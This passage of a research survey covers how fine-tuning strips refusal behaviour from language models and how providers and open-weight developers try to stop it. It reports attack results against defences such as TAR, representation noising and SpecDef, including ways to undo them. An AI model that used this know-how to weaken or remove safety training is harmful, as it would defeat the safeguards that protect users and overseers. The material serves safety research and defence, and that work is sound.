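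Repair may not need any training. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, put the original model's refusal direction back into derivative models for medicine, law and finance. In a preliminary test on a medical version of Llama 2, a strong jailbreak succeeded 31% of the time before the repair and 4% after it. Using the direction measured in the medical model itself lowered the rate only to 25%. Ordinary harmful requests already failed every time, so in this model the repair mainly strengthened resistance to jailbreaks.

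A company that finds its adapted model less safe can therefore hope to fix it with little effort, provided it still has the original model or a few safety examples. But this is no reason to expect the restored refusals to last, because a few other examples can remove them again. Someone who removed the refusals deliberately also has no wish to restore them.

### Where the explanations agree and differ

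All these accounts treat safety training as a small change to a model that still gets most of its abilities from pretraining. They differ on how to make that change harder to undo. According to the opening-words account, keeping the first few tokens of a response from changing during fine-tuning should work, and it did in two models with 7 billion weights each. The finding about sparse regions suggested freezing the important weights, but that mostly failed.

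The drift account implies that extra safety training gives little lasting protection. Yang and colleagues' results fit this, since all eight of their models lost their refusals however many examples the developers had used in safety training. Guo and colleagues found some benefit. They gave one version of each of two models 256 extra safety examples and another version about 10,000. After training on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, the Llama version with more safety training had a harmfulness rate of 59.6%, compared with 85.7% for the one with less. The gap was smaller for Qwen, at 67.5% compared with 72.4%.

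A return to pretrained behaviour cannot fully explain the effect either. In Qi, Panda and colleagues' tests, harmful fine-tuning raised Llama 2's harmfulness rate to 88.9%, well above the pretrained model's 68.6%. Gemma's rate ended slightly below that of its pretrained version, at 81.6% against 85.4%. Fine-tuning seems to have trained Llama to comply with harmful requests as well as weakening its refusals.

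It is harder to explain why harmless data weakens safety training than why harmful data does. The opening-words account covers harmless data fairly well, because harmless answers almost never begin with an apology, and limiting changes to the first tokens also reduced the damage from harmless data. It fits He and colleagues' finding that answers in list form do unusual harm. The drift account predicts some loss of safety from any new data, so it cannot explain why some datasets cause almost none without the refinement about large gradients. Springer and colleagues designed their theory for harmless data, but its central quantity has not been measured. The work on directions and sparse regions describes where refusal sits in a model but does not explain how training on mathematics problems weakens it.

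No theory yet predicts how many fine-tuning examples it takes to make a particular model stop refusing harmful requests. Springer and colleagues' overlap score comes closest because it doesn't require testing the model's answers, but it failed for LoRA, the cheapest fine-tuning method.

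## Protection when the provider runs the fine-tuning

Nobody can yet predict how much safety training a given dataset will remove from a model, but a company that sells fine-tuning access has less need to predict this. It can check the customer's data before training, change the training method, repair the model afterwards, or withhold it. Customers cannot opt out of these safeguards because they have no other way to train the model.

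### Screening the customer's data

OpenAI was already screening customers' files in 2023, but its screen flagged none of the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded. The researchers also ran the examples through other tools. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. Two other common filters flagged fewer of the requests (4% and 6%), and none of the three flagged more than 27% of the answers. GPT-4, given the usage policy and a scoring guide, gave all 100 examples the highest harmfulness score.

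A much better screen was therefore available at the time. But a screen also has to let honest customers through, and the test included no harmless files, so it can't show how many of those GPT-4 would have rejected. In 2025, users of OpenAI's developer forum complained that the company had blocked training files as unsafe, and one asked why a file had failed after passing the public moderation tool. The complaints don't prove that the files were harmless, but they suggest that OpenAI's screen had become stricter than its public tool.

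Data can also pass every check and still weaken a model's safety training, as ordinary instruction data did in the 2023 experiments. A minimum file size doesn't help much either. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets the minimum at ten examples, the number that was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

Screening also means inspecting data that customers may want to keep private, such as medical records or internal documents. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, tries to limit this exposure. According to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the checks run in a private workspace for each customer, and the service does not store training data for these checks. It records only whether the final model is "deployable or not deployable". This protects the customer's privacy but leaves Microsoft little to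 examine if the model later causes harm.

### Adding refusals to the training data

A provider can also add examples to the customer's file, pairing harmful requests with refusals. Qi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using safety examples that Bianchi and colleagues had published. The table shows the harmfulness rate after fine-tuning, with the number of added refusals in brackets.

| Customer's data | No refusals added | Smallest addition | Middle addition | Largest addition |
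|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 72.1% (10) | 26.4% (50) | 23.0% (100) |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 31.8% | 21.8% (250) | 19.7% (500) | 22.1% (1,000) |

Fifty refusals removed most of the damage from the harmful examples, and another 50 did little more. Neither dataset's rate returned to its starting level, which was 1.8% for the first row and 5.5% for the second. Qi and colleagues had expected this, because OpenAI's original safety training used human feedback as well as example answers, and the added refusals were only example answers.

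The provider also has to decide how many refusals to add without knowing how many harmful examples a file contains. Ten refusals against 100 harmful examples left the rate at 72.1%, so a small fixed addition would do little against a file containing only harmful data. Adding thousands to every file is also a problem, because too many safety examples make a model refuse harmless requests. Qi and colleagues did not measure how the added refusals affected the customer's own task.

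### Limiting what training can change

A provider can leave the data unchanged and restrict what training does to the model. One way is the modified loss that keeps the opening words of a reply close to the original. Two methods from 2026 protect other parts of the model's behaviour.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect the activations that control refusal. They first find a small set of refusal directions in the original model. They then freeze all of its weights and train small add-on modules that edit the activations as the model runs. The training minimises

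$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum \lVert P(\tilde{h} - h) \rVert^2$$

where the first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, *h* is an activation before the edit and *h̃* is the same activation after it. *P* keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions, λ sets how heavily the training penalises that part, and the sum covers the layers where the modules act. Suppose an edit moves an activation by 3 units along a refusal direction and 4 units at right angles to it. The penalty is 3², or 9, multiplied by λ, and the 4 units cost nothing. The model can therefore learn the customer's task in any direction that doesn't affect refusal.

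The researchers trained models on ten harmful examples and compared their method with ordinary LoRA and two earlier methods that also work on activations. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with harmful requests from AdvBench.

| Method | Harmful requests not refused | Answers with the top harmfulness score | School mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, no protection | 70.5% | 67% | 76.0% |
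| Circuit Breaker | 23.0% | 34% | 73.0% |
| RepBend | 12.0% | 28% | 70.5% |
| RefusalGuard | 0.9% | 21% | 67.0% |

Safer methods produce less accurate models. RefusalGuard lowered accuracy by nine points in mathematics and by 6.5 points on each of two other tests. Asif and Amiri call these losses modest, but a customer paying for a more accurate model might disagree.

The two safety measures also disagree, since a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests should not give fully harmful answers to a fifth of them. The model may have begun by refusing and then complied, as Tian and colleagues' coding models often did, or one of the measures may be unreliable. The top-score measure is closer to the harmfulness rate in Qi and colleagues' work, and by that measure RefusalGuard removed about two thirds of the damage rather than nearly all of it.

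*Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, by Wang and colleagues, constrains the model's choice of words instead. The method picks out the small set of tokens, such as "cannot", whose probabilities rose most in safety training. During fine-tuning, it compares the model with a frozen copy of the original and penalises changes in the model's confidence in those tokens at every position in the answer. It leaves the other tokens mostly free.

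Harmful training examples can lower the frozen copy's confidence in the safety tokens, because the copy also processes the harmful request and answer. Wang and colleagues therefore run the copy a second time without the user's request and blend the two sets of probabilities. By the standard count of six operations per weight and token, two of them for the forward pass, the two passes through the copy add up to two thirds to the computation of training, which is manageable for small jobs.

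The tests covered four models with 1 to 9 billion weights and three tasks (school mathematics, judging the sentiment of reviews and sorting news articles by topic), with up to 10% harmful data in the fine-tuning set. The fine-tuned models complied with 5.75% to 9.27% of harmful requests on one test set and 13.5% to 29.5% on another. Accuracy on the tasks stayed close to what ordinary fine-tuning achieves, so the method reduced accuracy less than RefusalGuard did.

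LoRA, which Microsoft uses for the fine-tuning it sells, also restricts what training can change, but it offers little protection against even ten harmful examples, as the 70.5% in Asif and Amiri's comparison shows.

### Repairing the trained model

After fine-tuning, the provider still has the original model and can use it to repair the fine-tuned one. Two papers from November 2026 do this by adding the original model's refusal direction to the fine-tuned model's weights, without further training.

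Chhabra and colleagues change a weight matrix *W* in one layer of the fine-tuned model to

$$W' = W + \alpha \, r r^{\top} \tilde{W}$$

where *r* is the original model's refusal direction and α sets the strength of the repair. *W̃* is the part of the matrix that is most active on harmful requests. If the layer used to output *h*, it now outputs *h* + β*r*, so the change pushes the output along the refusal direction. The size of the push, β, depends on how closely the layer's activity resembles its activity on harmful requests. It should be near zero on harmless ones.

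They tested the repair on five public models that other people had adapted for medicine, law or finance. The figures are the percentages of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the repair.

| Model | Plain harmful requests | With an automated jailbreak | Harmful requests in the model's own field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0 → 0 | 31 → 6 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama 2, law | 0 → 0 | 66 → 43 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
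| Llama 2, finance | 0 → 0 | 62 → 47 | 8.5 → 7.1 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21 → 0 | 66 → 1 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

The repair worked best on the Gemma finance model, which had lost the most safety. All three Llama models had kept refusing plain requests, so the repair could only reduce how often the other two kinds of attack succeeded. It did least for the Llama finance model, on which both kinds succeeded as often as before.

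Adding a refusal direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Four earlier methods raised these models' rate of false refusals by an average of 7.5 to 94 percentage points, depending on the method. Chhabra and colleagues' repair changed the rate by between −0.8 and +1.3 points on 1,000 harmless instructions. General test scores changed by no more than 3.5 points, except that the Gemma finance model fell from 91% to 86% on a set of yes-or-no questions. Each model needed its own settings, which would add work for a provider with thousands of customers. The tests covered only models adapted with ordinary professional data, so they don't show whether the repair would work after deliberately harmful training.

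Han and Takahashi designed their patch to avoid handling each model separately. They extract a safety direction once from the official instruction-trained model and package it as a small add-on in LoRA format. An operator can attach it to any derivative of that model and detach it later.

On the eight public Llama derivatives already examined, the patch raised the average safety score by 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 points the models had lost. The overall score, an equally weighted average of safety, resistance to misuse for hacking, acceptance of harmless requests, and knowledge and reasoning, had fallen by 4.2 points. The patch recovered about 2.3 of those points, with the gain in safety alone accounting for about 2.1. It did little for knowledge and reasoning, where the derivatives had lost the most. On the Qwen models, the patch recovered about 36% of the overall loss, with a sharper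 trade-off between safety and both helpfulness and general ability.

Han and Takahashi do not claim that the patch withstands an attacker who adapts to it or has the weights. They warn that publishing such directions could also help people weaken models. Both problems are smaller for a provider that runs the fine-tuning, because the customer never receives the patch and cannot detach it.

### Testing before release

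A provider can also test the finished model and refuse to release it if it fails. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes safety checks in 13 categories, including threats, hate, instructions for self-harm, sexual content involving minors and advice on illegal acts. Each category has a threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many answers fail. The customer learns which categories failed and can change the data and try again. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own tests, since its checks are not specific to any customer's use.

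Microsoft simulates conversations with the fine-tuned model and checks the answers for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. Customers cannot change the thresholds, and Microsoft does not charge for a training run whose model fails. Neither company's guide states its thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how much loss of safety either company accepts.

Microsoft's four categories leave out the subjects on which harmless data did the most damage in Qi and colleagues' experiments: malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. OpenAI's category for illegal acts should catch much of the first three. A test that uses only harmful requests would also miss much emergent misalignment.

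A model can also pass every test and still have behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. Good test results are therefore better evidence against accidental damage by a customer than against deliberate changes.

### What the companies offer in late 2026

OpenAI has almost finished closing its self-service fine-tuning. Since 2 July 2026, it has accepted new jobs only from organisations that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will stop taking new jobs altogether on 6 January 2027. On 14 January, it will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller "mini" versions, and customers' fine-tuned versions of those models will stop working at the same time. OpenAI's notice gives no reason for closing the service, so the closure is not evidence that its safety checks had failed.

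Customers could still fine-tune some of the same models elsewhere. Microsoft announced that from April 2026 it would be the only company offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It promised to let customers fine-tune GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026 and to run their fine-tuned versions until 31 March 2027.

Google was still offering fine-tuning of its Gemini models in July 2026, according to Google Cloud's guide. Google also runs filters that block harmful prompts and answers. Customers can adjust some of these but not others, such as the one that mainly catches child sexual abuse material. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that the filters "don't directly influence the model's behavior". The filters are separate from the model, so fine-tuning that weakens the model's refusals cannot weaken them. They can still miss harmful answers, and they have more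 to catch when the model no longer refuses.

Anthropic's models have been available for fine-tuning through AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS announced the service for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, but that doesn't show that customers can fine-tune current Claude models. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own Nova models among those customers can train in 2026.

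Amazon also monitors how people use the models it hosts, under rules that vary by model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it keeps all prompts and answers for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days so that software can look for abuse. For most OpenAI models it keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, a rule that doesn't apply to the open-weight gpt-oss models. This monitoring doesn't cover the data that a customer trained a model on, but it could reveal a dangerous model that had passed its tests if somebody used it for something the software recognises as abuse.

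Some services also fine-tune open-weight models. Microsoft's offers Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b alongside OpenAI models whose weights are not public. Checking a fine-tuning job on an open-weight model can protect a business from accidentally damaging its own model, but it cannot stop a customer who wants to remove the refusals, because they can download the same weights for free and fine-tune them elsewhere.

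## Attempts to make published weights resist retraining

A fine-tuning service's protections work only while the developer runs the training, as Hossain and colleagues point out. Once the weights are public, users can skip those protections, along with any filter or repair patch the developer publishes. Only protections built into the weights before release reach every user.

A protection against retraining could keep a business from weakening a model's safeguards by accident, or it could hinder someone trying to remove them. Stopping a deliberate attacker is much harder, because the attacker can try many methods and needs only one to work. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) compare evaluating these protections to rating a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert burglar with a limited set of common tools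 for 15 minutes. A claim that a model resists retraining needs similar limits on the attacker's methods and resources. Researchers usually leave out attackers who could afford to train a comparable model from scratch, since they have no need to break the protection.

### Training against simulated tampering

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues proposed an early version of built-in resistance in *Self-Destructing Models* (2022). They wanted to publish models that stay good at their intended job but are hard to adapt to a harmful one, so that misuse would take more computing, data and talent. They used meta-learning, which trains a model on the results of many simulated learning runs. Developers normally use it to find weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly, but they looked for weights from which it learns a harmful task badly.

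Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended the idea to modern chat models with a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. They begin by adding an ordinary safeguard. To restrict knowledge useful for weapons, for example, they train the model so that its activations on dangerous text resemble random patterns. They then train the weights to minimise

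$$\lambda_{\text{TR}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] \; + \; \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

θ is the set of weights that the developer will publish, and attack(θ) is what those weights become after a simulated attack, which the software draws at random from a collection 𝒜 of fine-tuning runs. 𝓛<sub>TR</sub> is low when the attacked copy still lacks the dangerous ability, and 𝔼 is the average over attacks. The two λs set how much weight each term gets.

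The problem has two levels because each evaluation of the first term requires a complete training run. The software fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and works out which change to the attacked copy would make it worse at the dangerous subject. It then applies that change to the original weights and repeats the process 750 times. An exact calculation would trace the effect of each original weight through all 64 steps. TAR instead approximates the attack as a fixed shift in the weights.

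The second term protects the model's other abilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_{\theta}(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert^2\big]$$

Here *x* is a harmless text, 𝓛<sub>LM</sub> is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and *h* is the model's activations. The squared difference penalises activations that move away from those of θ<sub>0</sub>, the model before this stage.

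The choice of 𝓛<sub>TR</sub> mattered a great deal. Henderson and colleagues tried to make the attacker's own loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of a simulated attack and then fell back, so an attacker who kept training would have succeeded. They did better by maximising entropy, which measures how evenly the attacked copy spreads its probabilities over possible next words. A model that gives four words a 25% chance each has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that gives one word 97% and the other three 1% each has an entropy of about 0.24 bits. With high entropy as the goal, the simulated attacker eventually failed at all 64 steps.

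Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked it with up to 26 fine-tuning runs per subject, most of 500 steps. They tested it on WMDP, a multiple-choice proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method of suppressing knowledge.

| Subject | WMDP score, original model | After tampering, RMU | After tampering, TAR | General knowledge, original | General knowledge, TAR |
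|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

RMU lost nearly all its effect under attack. TAR kept most of its effect, but it lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. The general-knowledge test also has four choices per question, so a fall from 67.3% to 54.7% means that the share of answers the model knows, rather than guesses, dropped from roughly 56% to 40%.

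TAR did much less to preserve refusal. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. Tamirisa and colleagues also acknowledged that TAR protected unevenly against LoRA and against some learning rates missing from the simulated attacks. They expected future work to fix this easily.

### Scrambling the model's picture of harmful content

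An approach that takes less computation skips the simulated attacks and tries to destroy whatever an attacker would want to recover. In representation noising, introduced by Domenic Rosati and others in 2024, the developer trains the model so that its activations on harmful questions and answers look like random noise at every layer. Rosati and colleagues reported that a protected Llama 2 chat model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

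Circuit breaking has a similar aim. The developer trains small add-on modules to keep activations on harmless text unchanged and to turn activations on harmful text at right angles to their original direction. If an activation consisted of two numbers, (3, 4), the training might turn it into (4, −3). Because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0, the new activation has no component along the old one, so any later layer that worked by detecting the old pattern would no longer detect it.

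Circuit breaking works well against hostile prompts but badly against retraining. O'Brien and colleagues found that it quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned a protected model on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. In Tamirisa and colleagues' refusal tests, after tampering, harmful requests succeeded 84.8% of the time against a circuit-broken model, compared with 72.5% against the same model without circuit breaking. The rate for representation noising was 74.5%, though on a different base model.

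Both methods train the model to process harmful text differently, without checking how easily further training could reverse the change.

### What happened when others repeated the tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues tested representation noising and TAR on the models their developers had released, using only the kinds of attack the developers claimed these methods could withstand. They first reran the original tests. The code for representation noising always presented the training examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

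The same thing happened with TAR. According to the original paper, two of three attacks failed completely and the third raised the biology score only to about 45%. In the new runs, the best of five attempts with each attack scored above 60%, close to the score of the model before TAR.

Averages hide this weakness. If a protection defeats 70% of attempts, the chance that it defeats five independent attempts in a row is 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17%, so an attacker who tries five times succeeds at least once about 83% of the time. Tamirisa and colleagues' average of 35.2% after tampering can be accurate, but it gives little information about an attacker who keeps the best result.

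Small changes to the retraining setup weakened the defenses further. Attacks succeeded more consistently when Qi, Wei and colleagues replaced the developers' own training code with a widely used standard program. Fine-tuning on biology text that the model was meant to retain also restored much of the knowledge it was meant to have lost. When they examined why TAR had worked at all, they found that the first steps of retraining produced enormous gradients, which probably wrecked the model. An attack that gets past those first steps meets little further resistance.

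The first version of TAR had not even removed the knowledge. The model scored about 25% on the standard test, which compares the probabilities it assigns to the four answer letters. When the researchers put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the answers, it scored above 45%. By then, the developers had found an error in their training data and released a second version without this problem, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

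Its general abilities had also suffered far more than a test of general knowledge suggests.

| Test | Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Second TAR version |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| Writing code | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered | 4.3% | 18.8% |

A model can answer multiple-choice knowledge questions correctly even if it can no longer write a coherent solution to an arithmetic problem. In the last row, TAR's training, aimed at dangerous biology, apparently weakened some of the model's ordinary refusals, much as other fine-tuning does, which is a drawback in a safety method.

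Hossain and colleagues later tested TAR in TamperBench, where it lowered the worst-case harmfulness score from the ordinary model's 0.88 to 0.76. The score on MMLU-Pro, their measure of general ability, had already fallen from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. TamperBench's harmfulness score is higher for specific and convincing answers, so it may have fallen partly because the weakened model writes worse instructions.

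They also applied seven published defences, including their own implementation of TAR, to three models with 8 billion weights. Four changed average harmfulness under attack by no more than 0.04 on the two chat models. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09 and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

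Casper and colleagues describe the same pattern across the field. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred training steps at most. The TAR paper's claim also shrank, from as many as 5,000 steps in the version that Qi, Wei and colleagues examined to hundreds in the revised version.

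Even a sound result on fine-tuning would cover only part of the problem. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to retrain it, since they can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering the pretraining data avoids the main weakness of these methods, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge instead of uncovering it.

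O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents in two stages. They first flagged those that contained at least two suspicious terms from a keyword list, then used a small classifier to check whether each flagged document was really about dangerous biology. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

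The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The protections that the team added after pretraining, including circuit breaking, failed more than ten times sooner. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore any of the missing knowledge.

The attack was large for fine-tuning, probably using more than 12,000 times as many tokens as the ten-example experiments of 2023. It was still small next to the models' pretraining, which used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack used.

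In a less favourable outside test, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues retrained the strictly filtered model and counted the steps it took to score above 60% on the WMDP biology questions (*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, 2026). At one learning rate it reached 48% after 510 steps, but at a higher rate it passed 60% after an average of 126 steps.

The two results may differ partly because the tests did. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original WMDP biology questions right, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered model scored 41% in Rosati and colleagues' test before any retraining, well above guessing, which suggests that such shortcuts helped it. Retraining could then raise the score partly by teaching the model to use these shortcuts better. Until someone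 runs the stronger attack on the stricter questions, the 10,000-step figure is best read as the result of one set of attacks by the team that built the defence.

The other weakness of filtering, which nobody disputes, is that the models can still use dangerous information that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. However, someone who can find the right document needs the model less.

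Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them fail even when the prompt contained the answer. But none of the combined defenses worked when the researchers fine-tuned the models first and then supplied the abstracts. The researchers also trained models on false information about biological threats, hoping it would be harder to correct than missing information. This did no better than filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores.

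In the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, technical staff name training data curation and testing by auditors with full access to the weights as the two most important techniques for open-weight models. The Institute's researchers helped write the filtering study, so this endorsement of curation is not independent, but the evidence for rival methods is weaker. The Institute judges that attackers can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning methods in minutes with dozens of examples.

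### Slowing down later training

Rosati and colleagues set out to explain what many of these defences have in common. Their answer is that a defence of this kind tries to increase the number of steps that harmful training needs. In the most favourable case for the attacker, the standard guarantee for training that uses gradients is

$$k \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

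where *k* is the number of steps, θ<sub>0</sub> is the set of weights at the start, θ<sub>*</sub> is the set that the attacker wants to reach, and ε is how close to the lowest possible loss they need to get. *L* limits how sharply the loss curves. On a sharply curved surface a large step overshoots, so training has to take small ones.

A defender could try to increase the distance between θ<sub>0</sub> and θ<sub>*</sub>, but a pretrained model already starts close to the weights it needs for most tasks. Trapping the training in a poor solution is also unpromising, because such traps are rare in large networks and hard to find. The remaining option is to increase *L*, and making it 10,000 times as large multiplies the number of steps by about 100.

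A developer can raise the curvature without changing anything the model writes. For example, if a model has a single weight *w* and computes *y* = *wx*, a developer could replace *w* with two weights, *a* = 10,000*w* and *b* = 1/10,000, and compute *y* = *bax*. The output is the same, but adding 0.001 to *b* now makes it eleven times as large, so a training step that used to be harmless ruins the model. Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, does the equivalent to a few of a real model's weight matrices, and took under 15 seconds for a model with 20 billion weights.

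On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, SpecDef changed general test scores by at most about one point. With a multiplier of 10,000, every attempt to restore the suppressed biology knowledge made the model collapse at all five learning rates. All ten earlier defences tested failed at some learning rate. TAR's score was 31% after 510 steps at the lowest rate, but at higher rates it passed 60% after 66 to 126 steps. The unprotected model took 10 to 30 steps to do so at those rates, though it started from a higher score.

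SpecDef with too small a multiplier can be worse than no defense. At the lowest learning rate, training on harmful answers took 293 steps to pass the researchers' threshold without SpecDef and about 33 with a multiplier of 1,000, because larger gradients speed up training until they are large enough to break it. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning as thoroughly as harmful fine-tuning, which removes one of the main reasons to publish weights.

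The paper's more lasting contribution is a proof that this kind of defence has a limited effect on a knowledgeable attacker. Rosati and colleagues first show that, under common assumptions about neural networks, a developer can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. They then show how cheaply an attacker can undo such a change. Let *M* be the largest factor by which any weight matrix in the model stretches its input. For a model with *n* layers, an attacker who adds at most (*k* − 1) × *n* layers can reduce that factor to

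$$M^{1/k}$$

without changing the model's output. (This *k* is a whole number that the attacker chooses, not a count of steps.) If the developer has raised the factor to a million, tripling the number of layers brings it down to 100. If the developer squares it, to a trillion, the attacker needs six times the original number of layers. The defender's multiplier grows enormously while the attacker's cost merely doubles.

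The researchers confirmed this on a model with 360 million weights. Undoing a multiplier of 100,000 on every layer required a model about four times as large, and undoing one of 10 million required a model about ten times as large. In the second case, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. This adds real expense, but an attacker with a modest budget could afford it for a small model.

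Rosati and colleagues conclude that slowing down training can guard against accidents but cannot provide security, for which they suggest looking at special hardware and encryption. Casper and colleagues report that practical systems for running encrypted models handle only tens of millions of weights, and that tying a model to particular secure chips would suit only niche uses. In either case users could not run the model freely, so it would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. Rosati and colleagues' result does not obviously apply to filtering, which leaves knowledge out of the model and does not depend on curvature.

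### What partial resistance could buy

The clearest benefit of these defences is protection against accidents. A business that adapts a model for its own work does not run 40 searches for the most harmful settings. Hossain and colleagues tested a situation closer to this, using a weaker attack with a short training run in which 2% of the data was harmful. After they tuned the defences to this attack, one called Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model and from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. A version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on a third. None of these defences helped much against the full-strength attack. A developer could still reasonably use one to protect its customers, provided that it reduced the model's abilities only slightly and the developer described it accurately.

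Resistance to retraining can at best make deliberate misuse slower and more expensive. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack took about 17 hours on two processors. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the price of such an attack at about 200 dollars. Casper and colleagues suggest that thousands of steps of fine-tuning might cost only tens of dollars, and doubt that anyone has yet shown a meaningful barrier. They leave open whether an attacker would have trouble getting suitable training data, which could matter more than the computing.

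The forum post also estimates how much resistance a developer would need to allow time for other precautions, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It considers a protection that must cost more than 10,000 dollars to undo for the next three years. If better hardware alone makes computing cheaper by a factor of 1.4 a year, the protection has to cost about 27,000 dollars to undo today. If better training methods bring the yearly factor to 4.2, it has to cost about 700,000 dollars. These are rough extrapolations, but both figures are more than a hundred times the 200 dollars for Deep Ignorance.

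Larger models might be harder to retrain, and the post expresses this as

$$C = C_0 \left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{k}$$

where *C*<sub>0</sub> is the cost of undoing the protection in a model with *N*<sub>0</sub> weights, *C* is the cost for a model with *N* weights, and *k* is an unknown exponent. Starting from 200 dollars at 7 billion weights, a model with 700 billion weights would reach 27,000 dollars if *k* were about 1.07, and 700,000 dollars if it were about 1.8. The writer knew of no published measurement of *k* for any protection. It could well be below 1, because larger models learn from fewer examples and can work out missing facts from related ones.

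Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that it is far too early to dismiss built-in safeguards and that developers should invest more in them. The filtering results give this some support because filtering was a large improvement on earlier methods. But the price of retraining matters only to attackers for whom it is a large part of the total cost. It might deter someone with little money or skill, unless AI agents make the technical work easy. Spending $10,000 on computing is unlikely to deter someone who can already pay for the laboratory work of making a biological weapon.

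## What a proof of safety training establishes

Current defences cannot reliably stop people from undoing safety training, but a developer can still try to prove that it did the training. Most developers now describe the training in a model card, which readers have to take on trust. An attestation would let outsiders check the claim. Researchers have proposed doing this by repeating parts of the training run, having secure hardware sign a record of it, or proving mathematically that each step was correct.

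### Repeating parts of the run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that whoever trains a model should keep a log with four parts:

$$P = (W, I, H, A)$$

*W* holds checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the trainer saves every *k* steps. *I* lists the examples in each batch. *H* holds a digest of those examples, a short code computed from the data that in practice changes if any of the data changes. *A* holds the other settings, such as the learning rate. The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date.

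The verifier does not repeat the whole run. For each pass through the data, it measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and picks the few largest jumps, because someone who forged the log to save work would probably have had to cover the gaps with large jumps. It then loads the checkpoint before each jump, repeats the next *k* steps on the logged data and accepts the result if

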